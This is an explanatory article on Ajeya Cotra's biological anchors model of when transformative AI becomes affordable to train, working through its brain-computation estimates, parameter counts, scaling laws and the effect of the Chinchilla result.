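# How the Biological Anchors Model Calculates When Transformative AI Becomes Affordable to Train

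## What the model calculates and what it consists of

The biological anchors model is a quantitative forecast of when artificial intelligence could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The model compares the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI system, which Cotra estimates from facts about brains and their evolution, with the computation a developer could afford in each future year. With her best-guess inputs, the chance that a developer could afford the required computation reaches 50% in 2052, which she rounds to 2050 as her median date for transformative AI.

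Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an impact on the world at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined the term roughly this way in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists his wording beside several later definitions, one of which requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. Open Philanthropy distinguishes TAI from a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. The definition covers AI's effects and doesn't specify the form of the software. Cotra uses economic growth to make it measurable. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that TAI would make growth ten times faster, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

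Cotra asks in which year an AI project could obtain the computation to train one transformative model, meaning a single trained system that would have this impact once many copies of it were running. She uses the date when such a training run becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when TAI arrives. The two dates could differ because several specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone could afford the single large one, or because the computation might be affordable while suitable training data and environments were still missing. Cotra told Filan that she considers this gap sizeable but smaller than the uncertainty within the biological anchors model, whose estimate of the required computation spans about 22 factors of ten.

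Cotra traces this approach to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s, who estimated how powerful a computer would need to be to match the brain, then extrapolated hardware prices to the year when such a computer would be cheap. Those forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they left out the large cost of finding a brain-like program for the computer to run. Her model adds this cost, which in machine learning is the cost of training.

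Open Philanthropy could use the answer to guide its funding. Karnofsky had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more, and the organisation was already working on that assumption. If the assumption held up, it would justify spending more on AI risk and funding particular institutions and techniques. Cotra told Filan that if she had found no plausible route to TAI within 30 years, slower work such as programmes for high-school students would have become more attractive.

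The report is dated July 2020 and grew out of discussions with two technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though Cotra states that the conclusions are her own. She posted it to the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. It was still a draft in 2022, when the research group Epoch AI published a visual guide to its more than 200 pages.

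### Training, FLOP and logarithmic scales

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training process sets these numbers, so nobody writes them by hand. The parameters start out random, and each time the network receives an example and produces an output, a fixed procedure adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have improved that output. Training repeats this cycle, often many millions of times. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of the model for lay readers, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats using a million labelled photographs.

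A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a network with twice as many parameters does twice as much arithmetic. A FLOP is one such operation, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. A brain or a chip has a rate in FLOP/s, while a training run uses a total number of FLOP, which people in the field call the run's "compute".

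Machines can run faster or slower than people, so Cotra often measures time in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that used a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also read a thousand times as fast as a person would perform the same number of FLOP per subjective second as a human reader's brain.

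Cotra writes 1e23 for a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Training AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. It was the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e31 is eight OOM more than 1e23, or a hundred million times as much. A doubling is about 0.3 OOM.

When an estimate is uncertain by many OOM, it makes sense to spread the probability over a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The simplest way to do this is with a log-uniform distribution, which gives each OOM in a range the same probability. As an invented example, suppose the compute needed for some task is log-uniform between 1e26 and 1e36 FLOP. Each of the ten OOM then holds 10% of the probability. Averaging the exponents gives the median, 1e31, which has half the probability on either side. The ordinary average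 of the two ends is 5e35, nearly five OOM higher.

### Why compute

Compute is appealing partly because it has a unit, whereas nobody has a standard measure for the quality of an algorithm or the usefulness of a dataset. Epoch AI's guide also gives substantive reasons to focus on compute. Many of the designs behind deep learning's successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. By the guide's figures, compute had grown ten-billionfold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate model size, training data and performance, also suggested that larger training runs would bring regular improvements.

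The second of these arguments has held up less well than the others. The 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years equals about 1.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the gain for frontier systems at about threefold a year.

Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force route to TAI. Epoch AI's guide suggests treating the date when this becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound", since someone may find a cheaper route first. Karnofsky thinks TAI could also arrive later than that date, because a project needs more than money for chips. It has to hire researchers, run experiments and, hardest of all, find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter.

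A commenter on Cotra's post replies that the framework can account for the concern about data. Someone who thinks data is the real constraint can raise the estimated requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. That seems right about the framework's structure, but the forecaster then has to supply a trend for which there is much less evidence.

### The calculation step by step

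The calculation has eight steps:

1. Estimate the size of the model: how many FLOP per subjective second a transformative model would perform, judging from the human brain, and how many parameters it would have.
2. Use a scaling law to turn the number of parameters into the number of data points needed for training.
3. Estimate the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This is the length of one data point.
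4. Multiply the three results to get the total training FLOP.
5. Make such an estimate under each of six hypotheses about which biological quantity is the right guide, and combine the six into one weighted average, a mixture distribution.
6. Work out the compute budget for each year: the dollars that the largest training run could cost, times the FLOP that a dollar buys.
7. Lower the requirement for each later year to allow for better algorithms.
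8. Read off, for each year, the probability that the requirement is no larger than the budget.

Steps 1 to 5 produce the 2020 training requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and architectures. The requirement is hypothetical. Most of its range is more computation than anyone could have paid for in 2020, and Cotra imagines researchers having roughly two to five years to work out how to set up the run.

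Two of the six hypotheses skip the first three steps and take the total directly from biology. For the others, step 4 is a single formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are the constants of the scaling law, which gives the number of data points as K × P^α.

Cotra works through a small, non-transformative example: a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. A person needs some hours to learn a new game well, and she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the scaling law gives about 6.5e10 data points. Training would then take 3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10, or about 2e25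 FLOP. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she calls optimistic for 2020, the run would cost about $200 million, and she is not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with so little commercial value.

The formula printed in the report has 1e11, the figure for FLOP per subjective second, where P, the parameter count, should be. That would give about 4e26 FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion. The report's stated result is different and matches the parameter count of 3e9, so the error is only in the printed formula.

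The invented distribution from above, log-uniform between 1e26 and 1e36 FLOP, illustrates the last three steps. If the largest project in a given year can buy 1e30 FLOP, its budget covers four of the ten OOM, so the probability that this is enough is 40%. If better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold, the range shifts to between 1e25 and 1e35 FLOP, and the same budget gives 50%. Multiplying the budget by ten instead, which converts physical FLOP into effective compute, also gives 50%, but making both adjustments would count the same progress twice.

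The model calculates the probability that the compute requirement is less than the compute available. Rohin Shah states this correctly near the beginning of his summary of the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2020), but further down he writes "greater" instead of "less".

### Distributions and single numbers

Cotra uses distributions for the inputs to the first four steps: the FLOP per subjective second, the number of parameters, both constants of the scaling law and the horizon length. Their product is also a distribution, and a very wide one. But the weights that combine the six hypotheses are single numbers, each her probability that a given hypothesis describes the cheapest workable route. They add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

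From step 6 onwards, the inputs are single numbers. Each year has one price of compute and one level of spending, which together give one compute budget. Under each hypothesis, the compute requirement falls along a fixed path. Shah describes the compute required as a distribution and the compute available as a point estimate.

All the spread in the final curve therefore comes from uncertainty about the 2020 requirement, and none from uncertainty about the trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought this made the model overconfident, since the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress are uncertain and may change over time. Astral Codex Ten quotes him with approval, and its own diagnosis supports his criticism. It concludes that the rate of algorithmic progress did more than any other input to make the forecast too late, and Cotra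 said she had spent less time on that rate than on any of the model's other three main components. Using a distribution for the rate would have put more probability on early dates and shown how strongly the result depended on it, though it would not have corrected the rate itself.

### The files

Cotra split the report into four documents only so that they would load faster. Part 1 gives an overview, defines terms, and estimates how much computation a transformative model performs when it runs. Part 2 covers training data and introduces the horizon length. Part 3 works through the six hypotheses and combines them into the 2020 training requirement. Part 4 turns that requirement into dates and answers objections.

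The calculations are in two other files, a Python notebook and a template spreadsheet. The notebook, *Biological anchor hypotheses for 2020 training computation requirements*, produces the distributions over training compute. The spreadsheet, *When required computation may be affordable*, produces the yearly probabilities. A reader who disagrees with Cotra about the size of the brain or the horizon length therefore has to change the notebook, while one who disagrees about hardware prices or spending has to change only the spreadsheet. Cotra also supplies three filled-in copies of the spreadsheet, with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive inputs. The first page of Part 3 lists all of these files and some supplementary ones: appendices, a folder of figures, a spreadsheet that extrapolates the data and compute needed to train models, and a second notebook on the history of compute prices.

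Because the draft kept changing, summaries of it do not always agree with it or with one another. Shah warned his readers that his figures dated from the day he read the report. Of the three brain-sized hypotheses, Epoch AI's guide centres the one that needs the least compute on about 1e32 FLOP, while Part 3 centres it on about 1e31. A tenfold difference is small beside the model's 22 OOM, but it is enough to mislead anyone trying to reproduce a particular number, so Part 3 and the notebook are safer sources for this than any summary.

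## Estimating the size of the model to be trained

The training formula has two inputs for model size, FLOP per subjective second (F) and number of parameters (P). Cotra estimates F first because computation is easier to compare across different kinds of program, then derives P from F. Her central values are about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 3e14 parameters.

A model with a higher F therefore takes more compute to run for each second of training, and it also needs more data because it has more parameters. With the exponent α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in F multiplies the training compute by 10^1.8, or about 63.

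In one subjective second, a language model processes three or four words, or roughly five tokens (words or parts of words). *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest machine learning chip, estimates that a leading language model performed between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP in each forward pass. Each pass processes one token, so such a model had an F of 5e11 to 5e12. The biological anchors model's central value for F is 2,000 to 20,000 times higher.

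### The brain's computation

The starting point for F is an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform.

His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate what it would cost to simulate each one. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, known as spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. Whatever else happens inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a simulation can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The arithmetic is short:

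1. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.
2. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 arriving spikes per second in the whole brain.
3. Simulating the effect of one arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which makes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates used a firing rate of around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

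The lower figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes a single addition. The other two OOM allow for more complicated effects and for learning, which changes the strength of synapses over time. A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, which again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Strictly, the two estimates should be added, but he considers that too precise for numbers this rough.

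The middle of the range is 1e15 FLOP/s on a logarithmic scale. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed.

The 1e15 figure is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to match the brain, not a theoretical minimum or a measurement of the FLOP that the brain literally performs. The shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing example is an old one. The builder can count the old bridge's bricks to learn how many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

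The range could be too low. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrived, it would need at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. One very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The range could also be much too high, because the brain may use large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity that a computer could store as one number.

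Carlsmith shows how far off the method could be by applying it to a computer chip, Nvidia's V100. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2e10 transistors and 1e9 ticks per second, that gives 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Overall, he finds the arguments for lower estimates for the brain stronger.

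As a check, Carlsmith also scales up from software that does part of the brain's work. An efficient image classifier uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. If this task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times the computation, the whole brain comes to 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the brain percentage and the factor of 100 as "very made-up", so the agreement with his main estimate is only weak support for it.

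### Adjusting for the architectures of 2020

F has to reflect how good algorithms were in 2020, because the biological anchors model lowers the compute requirement after that year to allow for better algorithms. A forecaster therefore can't simply use the brain estimate of 1e15 as F. The brain was the same in 1980, so someone using this method then would also have chosen 1e15, but for a model built with 1980 algorithms. Together, the two forecasts would imply that algorithms made no progress in 40 years.

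Cotra therefore raises the median by one OOM, to 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She also adds about two OOM to the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the centre of the distribution, so a value a hundred times above or below the median is unremarkable. Both adjustments are intuitive judgements based on several rough comparisons.

One comparison is between engineering and evolution, which have often solved the same problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an earlier essay by Scott Alexander, reproduces Open Philanthropy's list of examples. Engineered devices typically need two to three orders of magnitude (OOM) more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same performance. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over a week, to do what kidneys do with perhaps half a watt. Artificial hearts are worse than natural ones by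 one or two OOM, and photodetectors are worse than eyes by three or four. Solar panels are slightly more efficient than photosynthesis, but they take about four OOM longer to produce as much energy as went into making them.

These gaps are in energy and materials, and there's no strong reason to expect the gap in FLOP to be the same size. The list also includes computing, where the brain is estimated to be about 300 times more efficient per watt than a V100. That estimate assumes the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, so it isn't independent evidence about how to adjust 1e15.

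The list alone would justify adding two or three OOM. Cotra adds less because a transformative model only has to be good at the work people do today, whereas brains also had to find food, avoid predators and do everything else survival required. She guesses that this narrower task lowers the estimate by about one OOM. She also considers some more abstract points, which she treats as roughly cancelling out. Evolution had far longer to improve its designs, but engineers can plan ahead and copy what evolution found.

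Cotra also compares AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft, used about as much computation when it ran as a bee's brain does, and Cotra thinks it's reasonable to call them about equally sophisticated. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used somewhat more and seemed more sophisticated than a bee. Astral Codex Ten objects that it's unclear what AlphaStar and a bee are supposed to be equally impressive at, since bees don't play StarCraft.

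The objection is fair, but even a vague comparison can rule out very large errors. If training a transformative model took ten OOM more compute than Cotra estimates, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as a fruit fly. If it took ten OOM less, they should have matched primates or large birds. An error of one or two OOM would be much harder to detect with such a comparison, and the adjustment is only one OOM.

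### Testing the comparison on bees

Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern writing as guicost, made the comparison more exact in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* (2021) by choosing a single task, classifying images after seeing very few examples. In a 2004 experiment, bees entered a maze, saw a sample image and then chose among four others. A bee found sugar water if it flew to the image from the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The closest machine learning equivalent was a network that sorted small images into five categories with 73% accuracy after seeing one example of each.

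Shor estimated the bees' computation by applying Carlsmith's method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses. About a third of the bee's brain handles vision and learning, and Shor assumed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. These figures give 2e10 FLOP per image. The network used about 2e7 FLOP, about a thousandth as much.

If the same ratio held between human brains and transformative models, F would lie between 1e10 and 1e14. Putting this range into Cotra's model, with everything else unchanged, moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045, because the comparison favours the network in several ways. The network only classifies images, whereas a bee's brain does much else. The bees had also practised only matching identical images, and they learned the task from far fewer examples than the network. In a reply to the post,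 Rohin Shah said he would correct for such biases with a factor of about 50, so that a transformative model would need a twentieth as much computation as a human brain.

Cotra adjusts F upward, but even Shah's correction puts it at about 5e13, 200 times lower than 1e16. Since F also determines P, the training compute would fall by a factor of about 14,000, or just over four OOM. One task and a guess of five seconds are too little evidence for a change that large. But Cotra's upward adjustment rests on even looser comparisons, so her wide spread is easier to defend than her decision to raise the median.

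### From F to the number of parameters

Cotra derives P by estimating how many FLOP per second a network performs for each parameter. This is the number of FLOP per parameter in one forward pass multiplied by the number of forward passes per second.

Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter. A simple network performs about two, and networks that process images perform more because they apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture. Ratios above 100 occur mostly in pure image processing, which Cotra considers a poor guide to a transformative model. Within one type of architecture, the ratio stays roughly constant as the network grows, so she extends it to models far larger than any that existed at the time.

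She sets the number of forward passes at 0.1 to 10 per second, on three grounds:

- If parameters are like synapses, each should be active about as often as a synapse, which she puts at 0.1 to 2 times per second. (Carlsmith's own calculation uses 0.1 to 1.)
- People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about four, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up.
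- People react in about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots and the best video game players in about 100. A model that takes one action per pass would need four to ten passes per second to match them.

These rates apply to a model running at human speed. Developers can run the same model much faster, and Cotra expects that training on very long tasks would require thousands of passes per second to finish in a reasonable time. Using such a rate in this calculation while leaving F at 1e16 would make the parameter estimate far too low.

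Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 1e15 parameters, the figure in Astral Codex Ten's account. Cotra chooses a higher ratio of about 30. Models with fewer parameters need less data, so she expects researchers to look for architectures that do more computation per parameter.

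She applies this ratio by shifting the whole distribution for F left by 1.5 OOM, a factor of about 30, which centres the distribution for P near 3e14 parameters. That distribution therefore has the same width as the one for F, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the ratio, even though her range for the ratio covers four OOM.

A count of 3e14 is close to the number of synapses in the brain. This match is weak evidence for either F or the number of passes, because F already comes from a count of synapses, and part of the argument for the number of passes comes from how often synapses fire.

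Cotra presents the ratio as a rough empirical pattern and gives exceptions on both sides. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, performed an enormous amount of calculation with a small number of learned values. One of her six hypotheses, which takes P from the size of the human genome, also assumes far more computation per parameter than ordinary networks perform. Mixture-of-experts models, which have become much more important since 2020, perform less computation per parameter.

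### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts. For each token, a small part of the network selects a few experts, and only those process the token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic.

Cotra's example is GShard, a Google model from 2020. *Large Language Models* lists it at 6e11 parameters, compared with 1.75e11 for GPT-3, the best-known ordinary model of that year. Many of the most capable models now have the same kind of design as GShard. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

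Kimi K2 performs about 6.4e10 FLOP per forward pass, at two FLOP per active parameter. That is 0.06 FLOP for each parameter it contains, well below the 1 to 100 that Cotra gives for typical networks. If it processes five tokens per subjective second, it performs about 0.3 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. The table shows how many parameters a model with an F of 1e16 would have at this ratio and at the others.

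| Case | FLOP per parameter per subjective second | Parameters if F is 1e16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the 2020 range | 1,000 | 1e13 |
| Value chosen in 2020 | about 30 | 3e14 |
| Language model that uses all its parameters | about 10 | 1e15 |
| Kimi K2, counting all parameters | about 0.3 | 3e16 |
| Bottom of the 2020 range | 0.1 | 1e17 |

So for a given F, the mixture-of-experts design raises P. With Kimi K2's proportions, P would be about a hundred times Cotra's central value, though still inside her range. The data formula would then require about 40 times as many data points, but only if it should count every parameter. If it should count just the active ones, P is about 1e15, the same as for an ordinary language model. The formula comes from studies of models that use all their parameters in every pass, so it doesn't show which count is right.

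One can also hold P fixed and change F. A model with 3e14 parameters and Kimi K2's proportions would have an F of about 1e14, a hundredth of the central estimate, and would cost correspondingly less to train. This may be the better description if a model's abilities depend more on how much it stores than on how much arithmetic it does per token. But lowering F for this reason counts the same gain twice if the later allowance for algorithmic progress also includes it.

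## Estimating how much training data is needed

Cotra estimates the amount of training data from the number of parameters, using a scaling law:

D = K × P^α

D is the number of data points the model processes during training, and P is its number of parameters. The exponent α controls how fast the data requirement grows with model size. If α is 1, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much data. If α is 0.8, it needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3 times as much. K is a constant multiplier. Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, and her worked example uses a K of 1,700. For an ordinary language model, a data point is roughly one token, but it can be much longer for other tasks.

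### Choosing the exponent

It takes two points to determine a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, and at least ten to determine a curve with ten. Many results in learning theory extend this idea to neural networks and imply that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so that α is 1. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the report, it used this only as a weak starting assumption that experimental results could shift.

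Most of the shift came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on text it had not seen. Their results include two exponents, 0.74 and 0.37, which describe different relationships.

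The exponent of 0.74 describes how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. Kaplan and colleagues found that this formula fits the loss well:

Loss = [(N₀ / P)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀ / D]^0.103

N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. Inside the brackets, the first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. If only the model grows, the second term soon makes up most of the loss, and extra parameters help little. To keep the two terms in proportion, D has to grow as P^(0.076/0.103), or P^0.74. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times as much data. To keep the overfitting penalty below 0.02, roughly the difference in loss between two runs with different random starting values, a model needs at least 5,000 × P^0.74 tokens.

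The exponent of 0.37 applies when a developer wants the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train a very large model and stop long before it has learned all it can from the data. The best model size, P, grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the amount of data as the 0.27 power, so data grew as P^(0.27/0.73), or P^0.37. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data.

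These two trends can't both continue indefinitely, because if data grows only as P^0.37, a large enough model will have too little data to avoid overfitting. Lukas Finnveden (2022) notes in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* that Kaplan's laws therefore implied that data would grow faster at larger scales. This is a good reason to prefer the higher exponent for a model with 3e14 parameters.

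*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) points towards a much higher value. The Baidu researchers split large datasets into portions of increasing size and searched for the model that fitted each portion best. The best model size grew as the 0.57 power of the amount of data for image classification, and as the 0.69 to 0.92 power for language models. Because α describes how the data requirement grows with model size, it is the reciprocal of these exponents. An exponent of 0.72 gives an α of 1/0.72, or about 1.39, the value Shah's summary attributes to this paper.

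Shah's summary also says Cotra gave the Kaplan results more weight because they come closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, which is how much data a network needs to reach a target accuracy under normal training conditions. The Baidu team measured how much data a network can memorise. They removed regularisation, the techniques that discourage a network from memorising its examples, and looked for the smallest model that could overfit each portion of data. Cotra's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't make 0.74 precise. Kaplan and colleagues warn that they did not optimise regularisation as they varied model and dataset sizes.

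Finnveden's replica of the biological anchors calculation uses a normal distribution for α, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About two thirds of the probability therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and values as low as 0.37 or as high as 1.39 are unlikely.

The choice of α greatly affects the data estimate at this scale. Kaplan's formula for avoiding overfitting gives 2.3e10 data points at 1e9 parameters, and the table extrapolates from there to 3e14 parameters using each exponent.

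| α | Basis | Data points for 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Kaplan and colleagues, fixed compute budget | 2e12 |
| 0.74 | Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting | 3e14 |
| 0.8 | Cotra's central value | 6e14 |
| 1 | Learning theory | 7e15 |
| 1.39 | Hestness and colleagues | 9e17 |

### The multiplier and repeated passes

A developer can train a model on the same data several times. Each full pass over the data is called an epoch and uses compute, so D has to include each data point as many times as the model processes it. A formula like Kaplan's for overfitting instead gives the size of the dataset.

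In Kaplan and colleagues' standard training run, the model took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, for a total of 1.3e11 tokens. The dataset held only 2.3e10 tokens, so the model went through it nearly six times. Calculating the compute from the size of the dataset would give about a sixth of the true figure.

Cotra could have multiplied D by an estimated number of epochs. According to Shah's summary, she expected this number to be close to one and included the uncertainty about it in K. As a result, D can be larger than the number of distinct data points needed. If a model made four passes over its data, a D of 6e14 would require only 1.5e14 distinct data points.

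Finnveden's replica sets K indirectly, by specifying how much data a model with 1e12 parameters needs. This requirement has a median of 10^11.2 (about 1.6e11) data points and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the formula extends it to other model sizes. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 then triples the data requirement at 3e14 parameters, whereas the same change with K fixed at 1,700 would multiply it by almost 800. Anyone who changes α therefore has to recalculate K so that the formula still gives sensible results for models of known size.

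### A worked example and a disagreement about K

For a model with 3e14 parameters, the calculation is:

1. Raise the parameter count to the power α: (3e14)^0.8 is about 3.8e11.
2. Multiply by K: 1,700 × 3.8e11 is about 6.5e14 data points.

This is about two data points per parameter. Shah's summary gives 1e13 data points for a model of the same size, which is 65 times lower.

Most of the gap comes from K. The median in Finnveden's replica corresponds to a K of about 40, which gives 1.5e13 data points at 3e14 parameters, close to Shah's figure. Part 3 of the report is inconsistent about K. Cotra uses a K of 1,700 for the model that learns video games. Later, she estimates the cost of training a model with as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, and assumes roughly one data point per parameter, which corresponds to a K of about 60. A K of 1,700 would have given 28 data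 points per parameter. The two examples may come from different stages of the draft, but she doesn't explain the difference.

The training runs for GPT-3 and PaLM fall between the two values. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 1.75e11 parameters, on 3e11 tokens. For a model of this size, a K of 40 gives 4e10 tokens and a K of 1,700 gives 1.7e12. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model with 5.4e11 parameters, on 7.8e11 tokens. A K of about 300 fits both runs.

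A K of 300 also gives a result close to the centre of Cotra's published distributions. For 3e14 parameters, it gives 1.1e14 data points. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training would then take about 1e30 FLOP for each subjective second of horizon length, which is the centre of her distributions according to Shah's summary. Shah's own inputs multiply to only 1e29, and he suspects that the difference arises because Cotra multiplied whole distributions and he multiplied medians. The match doesn't show that Cotra used a K of 300, but it suggests that her published distributions are based on fewer data points than the 6.5e14 that a K of 1,700 gives. A reader who works through the formula by hand with 1,700 would therefore probably get a total several times larger than hers.

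### The Chinchilla result

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reached a different answer from Kaplan's on how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, so α is 1.

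*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind team's work, describes the three methods the team used. They varied the number of tokens for models of fixed size, varied the size of the model within fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula for the loss. They then tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and they trained it on about four times as much data. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks.

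The fitted formula explains why the ratio of data to parameters stays constant:

Loss = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × D, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less data. The balance is best when shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer lowers the loss. This happens when a × A / P^a equals b × B / D^b, so D grows as P^(a/b). If a and b are equal, D is a fixed multiple of P. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with both exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

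At 20 data points per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 data points. The size of the increase depends on which value of K this ratio replaces.

| K in the 2020 law | Data points for 3e14 parameters | Increase under the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 (worked example) | 6.5e14 | 9 times |
| 300 (fits GPT-3 and PaLM) | 1.1e14 | about 50 times |
| 40 (Finnveden's replica) | 1.5e13 | 400 times |

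With a K of 1,700, replacing the older law with the Chinchilla rule changes the data requirement by a little under one OOM. The change is small because the two laws require the same amount of data for a model with about 4.4 billion parameters. A model with 3e14 parameters is 4.8 OOM larger, and the laws' exponents differ by only 0.2, so their data requirements differ by 4.8 × 0.2 = 0.96 OOM.

With the lower K, putting the Chinchilla result into Finnveden's replica raised the median training compute by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. He centred α on 1 and used a median of 2.1e13 data points at 1e12 parameters. This implies about 6e15 data points for a model with 3e14 parameters, which would have been at about the 95th percentile of the replica's original distribution, so the result was surprising even though that distribution was very wide.

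The Chinchilla result describes a more efficient way to train, but it raises the estimated cost because the biological anchors model takes the number of parameters from the brain and holds it fixed. Under the result, a model of a given size is more expensive to train well, but smaller models also perform better. Finnveden points out that someone who extrapolates benchmark performance should therefore expect advanced AI sooner, whereas someone who starts from the size of the brain should expect it later.

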